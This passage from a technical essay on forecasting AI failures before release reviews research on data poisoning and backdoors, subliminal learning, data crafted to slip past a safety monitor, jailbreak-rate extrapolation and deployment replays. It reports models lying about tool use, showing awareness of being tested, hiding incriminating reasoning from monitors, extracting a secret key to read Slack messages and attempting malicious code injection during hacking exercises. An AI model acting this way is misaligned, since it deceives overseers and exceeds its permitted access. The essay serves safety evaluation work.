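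Even the success with direction is weaker than it looks. The smallest rise was 22 more unsafe answers out of 2,000, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues also subtracted the signatures, which ought to have the opposite effect. For the instructions on safety, subtracting raised the unsafe rate to 48.00%, slightly more than adding did. Perhaps disturbing the model in either direction made it less safe. For the other set of instructions, subtracting lowered the rate a little or left it about the same, as it should. Adding a random signature lowered the unsafe rate to 35.68%, so not every disturbance makes the model less safe.

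Wang and colleagues ran a second set of tests on data with a hidden bias. To make such data, researchers instruct a model to love pandas, for instance, and have it continue lists of numbers. People and language models then screened the data for anything related to the bias. Training on what was left still changed what Qwen3-14B named as its favourite:

| Favourite | Before | After | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
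| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two predictions are impressive because neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything in these datasets, even though the researchers had told GPT-4o that the data might contain hidden signals. But a developer who relied on the third prediction would expect the model to show only a slight preference for Reagan, when it actually names him almost every time.

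The method predicted that the preference for New York City would rise, but it fell. Fine-tuning on comparable data without the bias also lowered the preference, to 0.8%, so most of the fall came from fine-tuning in general. The method probably could not have predicted this, because it picks the strength at which a behaviour shows most clearly and so tends to predict increases.

The method is fast. For the panda data, a prediction took 449 seconds of computing, compared with 2,519 for the actual training. For Reagan, four examples out of 8,747 were enough to predict some increase. Every example in that dataset came from the biased model, though, and Wang and colleagues expect the task to be harder when biased examples are mixed with normal ones. The method can quickly show that something in the data deserves a closer look, but it can't measure how bad the problem is. It also needs access to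 a model's internal activity, which companies with closed models don't give to outsiders. Investigators also have to ask the right question, since nobody would have discovered the panda preference without asking about favourite animals.

The signature describes only the dataset as a whole. To identify which examples to remove, developers can use persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. To find it, the researchers have the model answer the same questions twice, once with instructions to show the trait and once with instructions to avoid it, and subtract the average activity in the second case from that in the first. They can then measure how much further each training example lies along this direction than the answer the model would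 have given by itself. Examples that lie much further along it are likely to push the model towards the trait. The method only covers traits that someone has chosen to look for, so a vector for flattery won't help find data that would make a model careless with other people's files.

### Forecasts by a second model

Another option is to have a language model read the data and forecast how training on it will change a model's behavior. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a test of this with more than 5,000 questions. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a particular failure mode, such as flattery or deception, significantly more common. To get the answers, the researchers trained 17 models on 32 datasets and measured each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions that have one misaligned option each.

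Leading models did badly when the researchers simply showed them some of the data and asked for a probability. Their scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5. Models that had to forecast the effect on themselves scored 0.448.

Chen and colleagues did much better by splitting up the task. One model explores the dataset and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns in it. A second pass uses the report to score how consistently the data push towards the failure mode, and how strongly they push towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical formula combines these two scores with how often the failure mode appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model already chooses the misaligned answer. This method raised the forecasting score to 0.801. The test used the five most capable models and datasets that had played no part in fitting the formula, so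 it is good evidence that such forecasts can carry over to a somewhat stronger model.

The forecaster is still wrong fairly often. On a set of questions where the failure mode emerged in exactly half the cases, it was right 69.7% of the time. In the full test, the failure mode emerged in about 22% of cases. If the forecaster is equally accurate whether or not the failure mode emerges, out of 100 combinations of model, dataset and failure mode it would catch 15 of the 22 where the failure mode emerges and raise 24 false alarms. This accuracy is good enough for deciding which datasets to examine first, but not for approving a dataset.

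The researchers also used the forecasts to clean UltraChat, a public collection of chats that had already passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. A classifier removed the examples that showed a forecast behaviour. The four models trained on the remaining data showed less misalignment on the multiple-choice questions than with no cleaning. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. Removing a random half of the dataset was the worst option for three of the four models, so removing data can itself do harm.

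These forecasts cover only the 16 failure modes that the researchers had listed. The score for misbehaviour of any kind was strongly correlated (0.79) with the number of failure modes that emerged, so a high score might help predict problems that aren't on the list. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this by hiding some failure modes from the forecaster during its training, but have not yet done so.

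### Data that pass inspection

Most of these methods assume that harmful data differ from harmless data in ways a reader or program can detect. The panda numbers are a counterexample to the simplest version of that assumption. They are a case of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that appear unrelated to the trait. Anthropic concludes that filtering may be insufficient to prevent this "even in principle", because the signals seem to lie in subtle statistical patterns rather than in explicit content, so searching the lists of numbers for references to pandas would not find them.

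A company may not be able to protect itself from subliminal learning just by tracking which model wrote its training data. That precaution could work if traits passed only between models with the same starting point, as the original research found, but Wang and colleagues cite later work in which traits also passed between different models.

Screening can also fail on readable text. In a stress test at Anthropic, described in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write training data that would pass a safety monitor and still misalign a small research model. Claude succeeded, given enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured Claude by allowing it unlimited practice against the monitor, which resembles only one of several defences that Anthropic uses. The experiment shows that data can pass a realistic screen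 and still be harmful, but not that such data are common in ordinary collections.

The effect of an example also depends on what else is in the training set. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned data, which is data designed to give a model an unwanted trait. Some poisoned data had little effect by themselves. When the researchers added clean data that contrasted with them, the model acquired a backdoor, meaning it showed the trait only when a certain trigger was present. An auditor who tested the two datasets separately would have approved both.

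This is surprising, because most people would expect clean data to dilute the poison. Clarke and colleagues' explanation resembles the problem of the asphalt rule. When two features always occur together, the data don't show which of them a trait belongs to, and adding other data can settle the question either way. On this account, no example is safe or dangerous by itself. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) similarly warns that filtering examples one at a time may not guarantee an aligned model, even if every remaining example is well behaved. Developers should therefore analyse the final mixture and repeat the analysis whenever it changes, which is a considerable burden for a company that adds new data every week.

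### Factors that nobody listed

Nobody is trying to poison the delivery company's data, but its engineers would still miss some hazards even if they used every suitable method in this section.

People on the campus are used to the robots, and students step aside for them without looking up from their phones. The robots' software may have learned that a person in the way will be gone in two seconds, and that it is safe to keep rolling slowly forward. In the port city, a tourist may crouch to photograph the robot, and a porter carrying a crate at the market may not see it.

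Nobody listed people's familiarity with robots as a factor, and it has the same value in all 200,000 images, so neither the coverage table nor slice discovery could reveal the gap. If someone had listed it, an empty row in the coverage table would have warned the company. If the data had included a few hundred encounters with startled visitors, slice discovery might have found them as a group with many errors. Data attribution needs a bad output to start from, and the forecasting methods need someone to supply a question.

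More computing power or a better algorithm would not change this. Suppose the factor, z, is 0 in every training example. In one city, z = 1 might make no difference to what the robots should do, while in another it might make their usual behaviour dangerous. The training data are the same in both cities, so every count, error rate, gradient and signature calculated from them is also the same, and telling the cities apart requires information from outside the data.

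HAZOP can bring in such knowledge if someone on the team thinks to ask how strangers will react to a robot. Footage of the new place can also reveal many factors that nobody listed, such as the trams, the cobbles and the market stalls. But the company would film the streets before its robots arrived, so the footage wouldn't show how people there react to them.

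## Forecasting rare failures from test scores

Suppose the delivery company shows its robots' network 1,000 photographs of roads, and the network recognises every one as a place to keep out of. By the rule of three, its error rate on such photographs is probably below 3 in 1,000, but that could still mean nearly 3,000 errors if the robots pass a million roads. The network also assigns a probability to each possible answer. A road to which it assigns a 40% probability of being a footpath came much closer to causing a failure than one to which it assigns 0.001%. A risk score is a number like this, which measures how close a system came to failing on one input.

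*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses risk scores to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. Developers test language models on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but the models then answer billions after deployment.

A prompt's score depends on p, the probability that the model gives a certain bad response to it, such as instructions for making a poison gas. A model that refuses a prompt once might comply on one try in 10,000. Researchers can estimate p by sending the same prompt many times. If the bad response is one exact sentence, they can also calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

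### Extending a line from the highest scores

The method has five steps:

1. Give each test prompt the score −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
2. Keep the ten highest scores.
3. For each of them, estimate S, the fraction of all prompts that would score higher. The highest of 1,000 scores gets an S of about 1 in 1,000, and the tenth highest gets about 1 in 100.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = a · score + b, to the ten points.
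5. Treat the worst of n prompts as one whose score only 1 prompt in n would exceed. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast, −(log n + b)/a.

A straight line through the probabilities themselves would soon forecast a p above 1. The double logarithm prevents this because the score has no upper limit, and every value of it corresponds to a p between 0 and 1.

Suppose that a test of 1,000 prompts gives a = −3 and b = −11.49. On this line, the tenth-worst prompt has a p of about 1 in 20,000 and the worst has a p of about 1%. Extending the line gives these forecasts:

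| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its probability of a bad response |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −0.76 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.78 | 63% |

For the last row, log n is 13.82, so the score is (13.82 − 11.49)/3 ≈ 0.78, and p = e^(−e^(−0.78)) ≈ 63%. The model would refuse even the worst prompt in the test 99 times out of 100, but the forecast is that a million prompts will include one that works about 63% of the time.

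The forecast depends on a slope estimated from only ten points. If the line still went through the worst test prompt, the forecast for a million prompts would be 86% with a slope of −2 and 44% with a slope of −4.

Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the highest of many random values follows one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is almost straight when plotted this way. The theory doesn't determine which pattern a language model's scores will follow. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by a loose analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training, so the case for the method depends mainly on whether its forecasts are accurate.

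A model can also be unsafe even if no single prompt is very dangerous. If each of 30,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a bad response, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. The researchers forecast this combined risk too, by randomly sampling many probabilities from the test scores and the extended line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts as a test set and forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training.

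The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten, gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The bell curve's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line's. When the researchers used the line to forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

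These large ratios are less alarming than they look because p was the probability of one exact sentence, which is usually tiny. A forecast of one in a trillion instead of one in a billion would count as an error of three orders of magnitude. In absolute terms, the average error in p was below 2 percentage points.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku was more realistic. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt and counted those that contained a key piece of the dangerous information, whatever the wording. The average error in p was 17 percentage points. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. That accuracy is useful but far from enough to approve a release.

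They also tested harmful choices by the model itself. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to set up a model as, for example, a medical or sales assistant. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average forecast error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points when no system prompt in the test set had made the model favour the harmful answer, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

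None of these forecasts extended beyond about a thousand times the size of the test set. As Jones and colleagues argue, reaching billions of prompts requires only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic plot, but nobody has generated billions of prompts to check whether the line stays straight.

### What has to be true for the line to hold

One assumption behind the forecast, described in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), is that the tail stays straight. The forecast will be too high if the highest scores level off as prompts get rarer, and too low if they climb faster and faster. Even with a straight tail, forecasts will have errors because the top ten scores in any test depend on luck. The usual way of estimating S also makes forecasts slightly too high on average, which may be one reason Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only a third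 of the time.

The other assumption is that the test set contains the kinds of input that cause the highest scores. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the scenes the robots encounter is a road paved like a footpath. A test of 1,000 random scenes has a 90% chance of including none of these roads, while a million scenes will include about a hundred. The ten riskiest test scenes might all be ordinary roads in deep shadow. Their scores could fit a line perfectly, and the forecast would still be far too low.

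In some new environments, the second assumption is certain to fail. More test scenes from the campus would make the company's line more precise, but it still wouldn't account for trams. Showing that the two places are similar overall wouldn't fix the forecast either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two environments can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, given enough inputs. If one scene in a million contains a tram, the average scene hardly changes, but the worst of ten million scenes may well be one of the ten with trams.

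Jones and colleagues did not address this problem. They drew their test prompts and later prompts from the same source, and a single model wrote all the prompts about a given substance from one set of instructions. These prompts probably resemble one another more than messages from real people do.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on real messages, using prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which were open models from two families with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

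One forecast, chosen to illustrate a large error, used 250 prompts to predict the worst of 2,050 others and was too low by a factor of about 60. The second set was only eight times as large, and both came from a random split of the same collection, so the method can fail badly even when the environment doesn't change. The results cover one collection of messages and one kind of bad response, so they don't establish that forecasts from real traffic are always too low. But all eleven errors underestimated the risk, which is a good reason not to use the method by itself to approve a release.

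### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's scores on common inputs contain no information about its scores on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They collect many sets of inputs and repeatedly split each one at random into a small part, which stands in for the test, and a large part, which stands in for later use. They fit the line to the small part, compare the line's forecasts with the highest scores in the large part, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the squared error.

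A model could also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. When the researchers trained without protection against this, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a bad response rose from about 11% to over 50%. They fixed this by letting each input's score influence training only in the direction that would lower that score.

The method was tested in two settings. In the first, a password game, a small language model is told never to reveal a password, and users try to extract it. Most of the prompts are moderately effective tricks, but 0.32% contain text that an algorithm has optimised to break the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a later set of 891 usually contains at least one. In the second setting, a simulated agent must cross a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps,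 and the rest have none.

The researchers compared their method with training the model simply to do better, and with leaving the model alone and correcting its forecasts by a formula learned from past errors. These are the factors by which each approach reduced the squared error on new passwords and layouts:

| Setting | Training for forecasts | Training to do better | Correcting the forecasts |
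|---|---|---|---|
| Password game | about 60 | less than 6 | less than 6 |
| Grid with traps | 14 | 15 | 6 |

These are squared errors, so the typical error shrank by a factor of about eight in the password game and four on the grid. Ordinary training did just as well on the grid. The new method did better there only when the researchers also corrected the forecasts afterwards, which raised its factor to 52 and that of ordinary training to 26.

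Some of the gain came from the training pushing the highest scores down and closer together, since errors shrink when there is less variation to forecast. Lower risk is welcome, but a company may not want to change a finished model so much. Schwarzer and Niekum developed a gentler version that keeps the scores near their original level and spread. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. These smaller reductions are probably better evidence that training can straighten a tail. The first attempts on the WildChat prompts, by contrast, had ruined the models' ability to reply.

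These tests used new passwords and layouts, but of the same kinds as in training. In one experiment, the researchers drew the small test sets only from the mildest family of prompts and the later sets from the harsher ones. This raised the untrained model's squared error from 3.1 to 13.8. Training under the same split reduced that error by a factor of 59, but it worked because it included samples of the harsher prompts.

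The delivery company would likewise need scenes with trams to make its robots' failures around trams forecastable. Those scenes would also let it teach the robots directly to stay off the track. Without them, training would not bring the risk scores for tram tracks closer to the line. The company might then forecast failures very well on the campus and trust its forecasts for the port city too much.

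### Replaying past traffic on a new model

A developer can test a new model on what people asked the previous one instead of inventing prompts. OpenAI does this by taking past conversations, deleting the old model's last response and having the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacements for misbehaviour, and the share it flags is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

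In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared such forecasts with what happened after several releases of GPT-5 models. They used about 1.3 million conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They settled the final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. Some of the results, per 100,000 responses, were:

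| Misbehaviour | Old model | Forecast | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first row is impressive because the replay correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. The least accurate forecast is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. That forecast was 21 times too low, and a forecast of no change would have been closer.

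OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that replay's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 releases. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

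Overall, though, replay's forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues point out that where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it was closer for 8 of 11 kinds. But this comparison favours replay, since a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where rates changed a lot, and nobody knows before a release which rates will do so.

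Replay can also reveal new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later replayed older conversations on that model, an automated search of the responses found it. The older conversations came from a model that didn't have this failure, but they contained the kind of request that triggers it. This is only one example, and the failure was fairly common.

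Another advantage of replays is that a model can hardly tell them from real use. When asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from each conventional test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is therefore less likely to get a misleadingly good result in a replay.

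To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic on GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would have reproduced the real rates, but this one did not, mainly because the replayed model ran and used its tools differently. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what people asked mattered less than the imperfect set-up. But the two sets of conversations came from the same chat product and were only about two months apart, so this result is weak evidence about a move to a very different use.

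The researchers also replayed much older traffic, 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, which gives some idea of how forecasts hold up. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. These results are encouraging for outside researchers, who have no access to OpenAI's private data, but only for ordinary chat.

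### New tools and new users

Replay is harder for agents, which run commands, edit files and send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model repeat such actions on live systems would be reckless. OpenAI instead has a second language model simulate the tools, using a copy of the original files and a record of what the real tools returned. In OpenAI's first tests, a judge had to pick the real session from a pair containing one real and one simulated session. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked the files and record, and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

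OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 sessions with Astra and 73 with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of these Astra sessions, a user had asked why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

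The difference is too large to be chance, but part of it may not be a difference in behaviour. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags, but this doesn't rule out awareness that a model didn't write down. The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there.

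The same document describes simulated hacking exercises that the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra, in which someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise, for instance by trying to get malicious code into outside software projects. Explicitly banning internet use reduced this to 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, so the institute is unsure whether it would do the same in reality. Employees who ask for help with failing tests rarely put a model in that position, so replaying their requests would probably not reveal the hazard.

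A replay can miss a failure just because it is rare. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Developers could replay more of the risky conversations and correct for the imbalance, or extrapolate from the highest risk scores, but both methods depend on the conversations they start from.

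Those conversations can't include requests that nobody had a reason to make. If a new model can send emails and the old one couldn't, almost no one in the past traffic will have asked for an email to be sent. People also give harder and more consequential jobs to a more capable model, and attackers change their approach once they see what it refuses. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some unforeseen failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

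Even familiar users may react differently to a new model. OpenAI's chat replays stop after one response, so they don't show what the user would have said next. The delivery company would have the same problem if it replayed its campus videos to test an update. If the new software drove towards a student instead of waiting, the student in the video would not react.

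## Hazard analysis, simulated testing and gradual deployment

A safety engineer doesn't need data from a robot to work out that it should not stop in front of a tram. Engineers find some hazards by reasoning about what a system must never do, and others by searching for failures in a simulator. They can also build a system to recognise unfamiliar situations, and limit its use at first so that surprises do less harm.

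### Working back from harm

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), which treats safety as a control problem. Dietterich adopts this view and counts the software, the regulators and the organisations that build and maintain the system as controllers. All of them have to compensate for disturbances such as budget cuts and strange objects on the road.

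A HAZOP team starts from the parts of a system and asks how each could deviate, whereas an STPA team starts from the harm. Take a driverless car approaching a freeway lane that a road crew has closed with cones. The team names the loss it wants to prevent, the death of a road worker, and the hazard that could lead to it, a car moving where people are working. It then maps who controls what. The crew places the cones, the software commands the steering and brakes, the sensors report back, and remote staff can step in. For each command, the team asks when it would be dangerous:

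| How a command can be unsafe | Example at the closed lane |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it when needed | The car does not change lanes before the cones begin |
| The software gives it when it is dangerous | The car steers between two cones to get away from a truck |
| It comes too early or too late | The car brakes only after entering the closed lane |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car leaves the lane but moves back before the closure ends |

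Last, the team looks for reasons the software might do these things. The cameras may miss the cones, the map may show the lane as open, or a remote worker may approve the wrong route. The software may also recognise the cones and still drive between them because the truck looks more dangerous. One of the causes Waymo gave for its first freeway recall was similar.

These hazards can occur without any part breaking, and analysts can identify them without knowing what the network has learned. The delivery company could list "the robot stops on the track when a tram is coming" in such a table without having any pictures of trams. But the table gives no probabilities, and writing a rule is much easier than teaching a system to follow it, as Waymo found with closed lanes.

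ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them. For the delivery robots, the four groups might look like this:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A cyclist crosses a dry path | A tram approaches, and the engineers have thought of trams |
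| Unknown | A brass band marches past, and the robots happen to wait | Strangers don't step aside, and nobody has thought of it |

Engineers deal with known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the system may go. They test to identify unknown hazards, but testing does not reveal how many remain. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that passing every scenario on a list does not establish how often a car will still fail, because coverage measures only what the testers tried.

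*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes ISO 21448 and similar standards for focusing on the vehicle's own functions and paying too little attention to its effect on other traffic. For example, a car that brakes hard to avoid one collision may cause another behind it.

It is hard to know how many of the hazards that appear after deployment these analyses would have found beforehand. In a fair test, a team would list the hazards it expects before deployment, then compare the list with the failures of the next few years. The closed-lane table above does not meet this standard because it was written when robotaxis were already known to drive into closed lanes.

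Some indirect evidence comes from *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, used existing scenario libraries and standards to choose 14 driving skills, such as turning left across traffic. The types of crash these skills cover accounted for 63.3% of crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. A short list chosen by experts can therefore cover most crashes by human drivers, but this is weaker evidence about driverless cars, which may crash in other ways.

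### Making danger common in a simulator

Serious crashes are so rare that a realistic simulator spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling solves this by making dangerous events more frequent in the simulation and then correcting the result for that change.

Suppose another driver runs a red light at 1 in 100,000 crossings, and the car under test crashes in 20% of those cases. Its true crash rate is then 2 per million crossings. A realistic simulation of 10,000 crossings would most likely contain no red-light runners. If engineers raise the frequency to 1 in 10, the same number of crossings will contain about 1,000 red-light runners and 200 crashes. Because the simulator made red-light running 10,000 times too common, each crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. The weighted total is 0.02 crashes in 10,000 crossings, or 2 per million, which matches the true rate. A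 realistic simulation would need about 100 million crossings to produce 200 crashes.

In general, if a situation x has probability P(x) in real traffic and Q(x) in the altered simulator, the estimate after n runs is

(1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] · c(xᵢ),

where c is 1 if run i ended in a crash and 0 if it did not. This is the same correction as reweighting the campus record for the port city. It works much better here because the engineers choose Q, so they can produce many dangerous situations and give each a tiny weight.

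Dietterich gives the example of a system that detects runways in images. Random sampling produced failures in 0.6% of cases, and a targeted search produced them in 57.2%. After reweighting, the targeted search gave an estimated failure rate of 0.58%, close to the random-sampling rate, and it yielded nearly a hundred times as many failures to study.

The Michigan team applied importance sampling to whole laps of Mcity, the university's test track, which has roundabouts, traffic lights and a stretch of city street. At each step, their program calculates a score for every nearby vehicle. For each manoeuvre the vehicle might make, it multiplies the probability that a human driver would make that manoeuvre by the probability that it would then cause a crash, and it adds up the results. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the adversary and makes its dangerous manoeuvres far more often than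 a person would, while the others drive normally. The weight for a lap is the product of the corrections at every step.

The program has no information about the car under test, so it estimates the chance of a crash from a model of human driving. The search will rarely test situations that people handle well, even if the car handles them badly. The estimate can be correct on average, but only if every dangerous manoeuvre keeps some chance of occurring. Even then, failures in rarely tested situations will seldom appear in the sample, and each will carry a large weight in the estimate.

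### What the Michigan tests found

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program widely used in research. It passed 6 of the 14 skill tests. It never hit anyone in 50 cases with a pedestrian at a marked crossing, but it had a collision in 79% of the 33 cases where the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. The testers deliberately included many difficult cases, so these are not rates for ordinary driving, but testing only at marked crossings would not have revealed the danger.

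In about 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware crashed at an estimated rate of once every 330 miles. Human drivers crash about once every 330,000 miles. The researchers accept that Autoware may be less advanced than commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the result is better evidence about the test than about robotaxis.

The laps also revealed faults that nobody had specifically looked for. When another car edged into its path in a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes got stuck trying to plan a new route, but only if the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other. Autoware's developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it. Autoware also failed to give way to aggressive drivers when it had priority, and it stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic lights. The developers had listed that last limitation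 in the manual, so they already knew the cause of at least one of the three problems.

To certify a skill from a few dozen cases, Liu and colleagues assume that a car that handles one case will also handle similar ones, with a narrower range of similar cases when the situation is harder. Skill tests based on this assumption can miss a fault that depends on a subtle difference in position, as the roundabout fault does.

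The team also tried the methods on real vehicles. A Tesla with its Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases it faced, five with a dummy car turning across its path and five with a dummy child crossing the road. Even if the cases had been a random sample, ten passes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The researchers present these trials only as a demonstration that the tests work on a track.

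Finding more bugs does not necessarily bring a larger gain in safety. Zhao and colleagues point out that a search for difficult scenarios might turn up only bugs that each cause one failure every 5,000 years. Fixing ten of those would prevent one failure in 500 years, while fixing a single bug that causes a failure every five years would prevent a hundred times as many. Importance sampling helps because, unlike many other search methods, it provides weights that indicate how often each kind of failure would occur in real traffic.

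### Scenarios from near misses and crash reports

Near misses in simulation are a good place to start searching for failures. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes a program that takes a simulated drive without a collision and projects all road users' paths forward to find moments when a collision was close. It then reruns a short clip around each moment after swapping a nearby vehicle for a faster or slower model or changing its steering. In experiments with 34,416 simulations, this exposed 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor and 129% more than choosing moments at random. Because the program only varies encounters already in the simulator, it would be a poor way to discover hazards the simulator lacks, such as trams.

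Crash reports are an outside source of situations for simulated testing. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) started with 2,295 reports of crashes involving driverless cars from the US regulator's files. They sorted the crashes by type of road, the movements of both vehicles and whether there was a work zone. They then used a language model to rewrite the descriptions as scenarios, converted the scenarios into simulator settings, and adjusted the settings to bring the vehicles closer together.

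Companies had blacked out the description in 384 of the reports. From the remaining 1,911, Parashar and Fan kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight, turning left or turning right, because their simulator could easily reproduce those movements. That left 235 crashes, about a tenth of the original number. Of these, 214 happened at intersections, one in a traffic circle and nine in work zones. The categories allow 25 combinations, and 14 of them appeared in the data.

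The researchers grouped the 235 crashes into 20 clusters and made one scenario for each. Seventeen scenarios matched their clusters in every category. Of the other three, two had a vehicle moving in the wrong direction and one contained a work zone that should not have been there.

They then tested a simple driving program, which crashed in the first version of four scenarios. These were the only scenarios with a work zone, which one of them included by mistake. The program reacted less to small objects such as cones than to other vehicles. Work zones made up only 4% of the usable reports, so a test suite based on the frequency of past crashes would have included few tests of this weakness.

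Although the scenarios are based on crash reports, they don't always describe what happened. When a report contained no useful details, the language model made up a plausible crash. It also replaced some events that Parashar and Fan considered irrelevant to the program under test. Crash reports also cover only crashes that have already happened and been reported, so they have the same gaps as other incident records.

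### What a simulator leaves out

If the simulator doesn't include a tram, searching it can't show what the robots do in front of one. A more powerful search only covers the simulated world more thoroughly.

The Michigan simulator shows how much a careful model can leave out, even when its traffic is realistic in many ways. Each simulated driver sometimes overlooks a neighbouring vehicle, and the team adjusted how often this happens until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics. With only human drivers, the simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality. That agreement is reassuring, but it partly results from the tuning.

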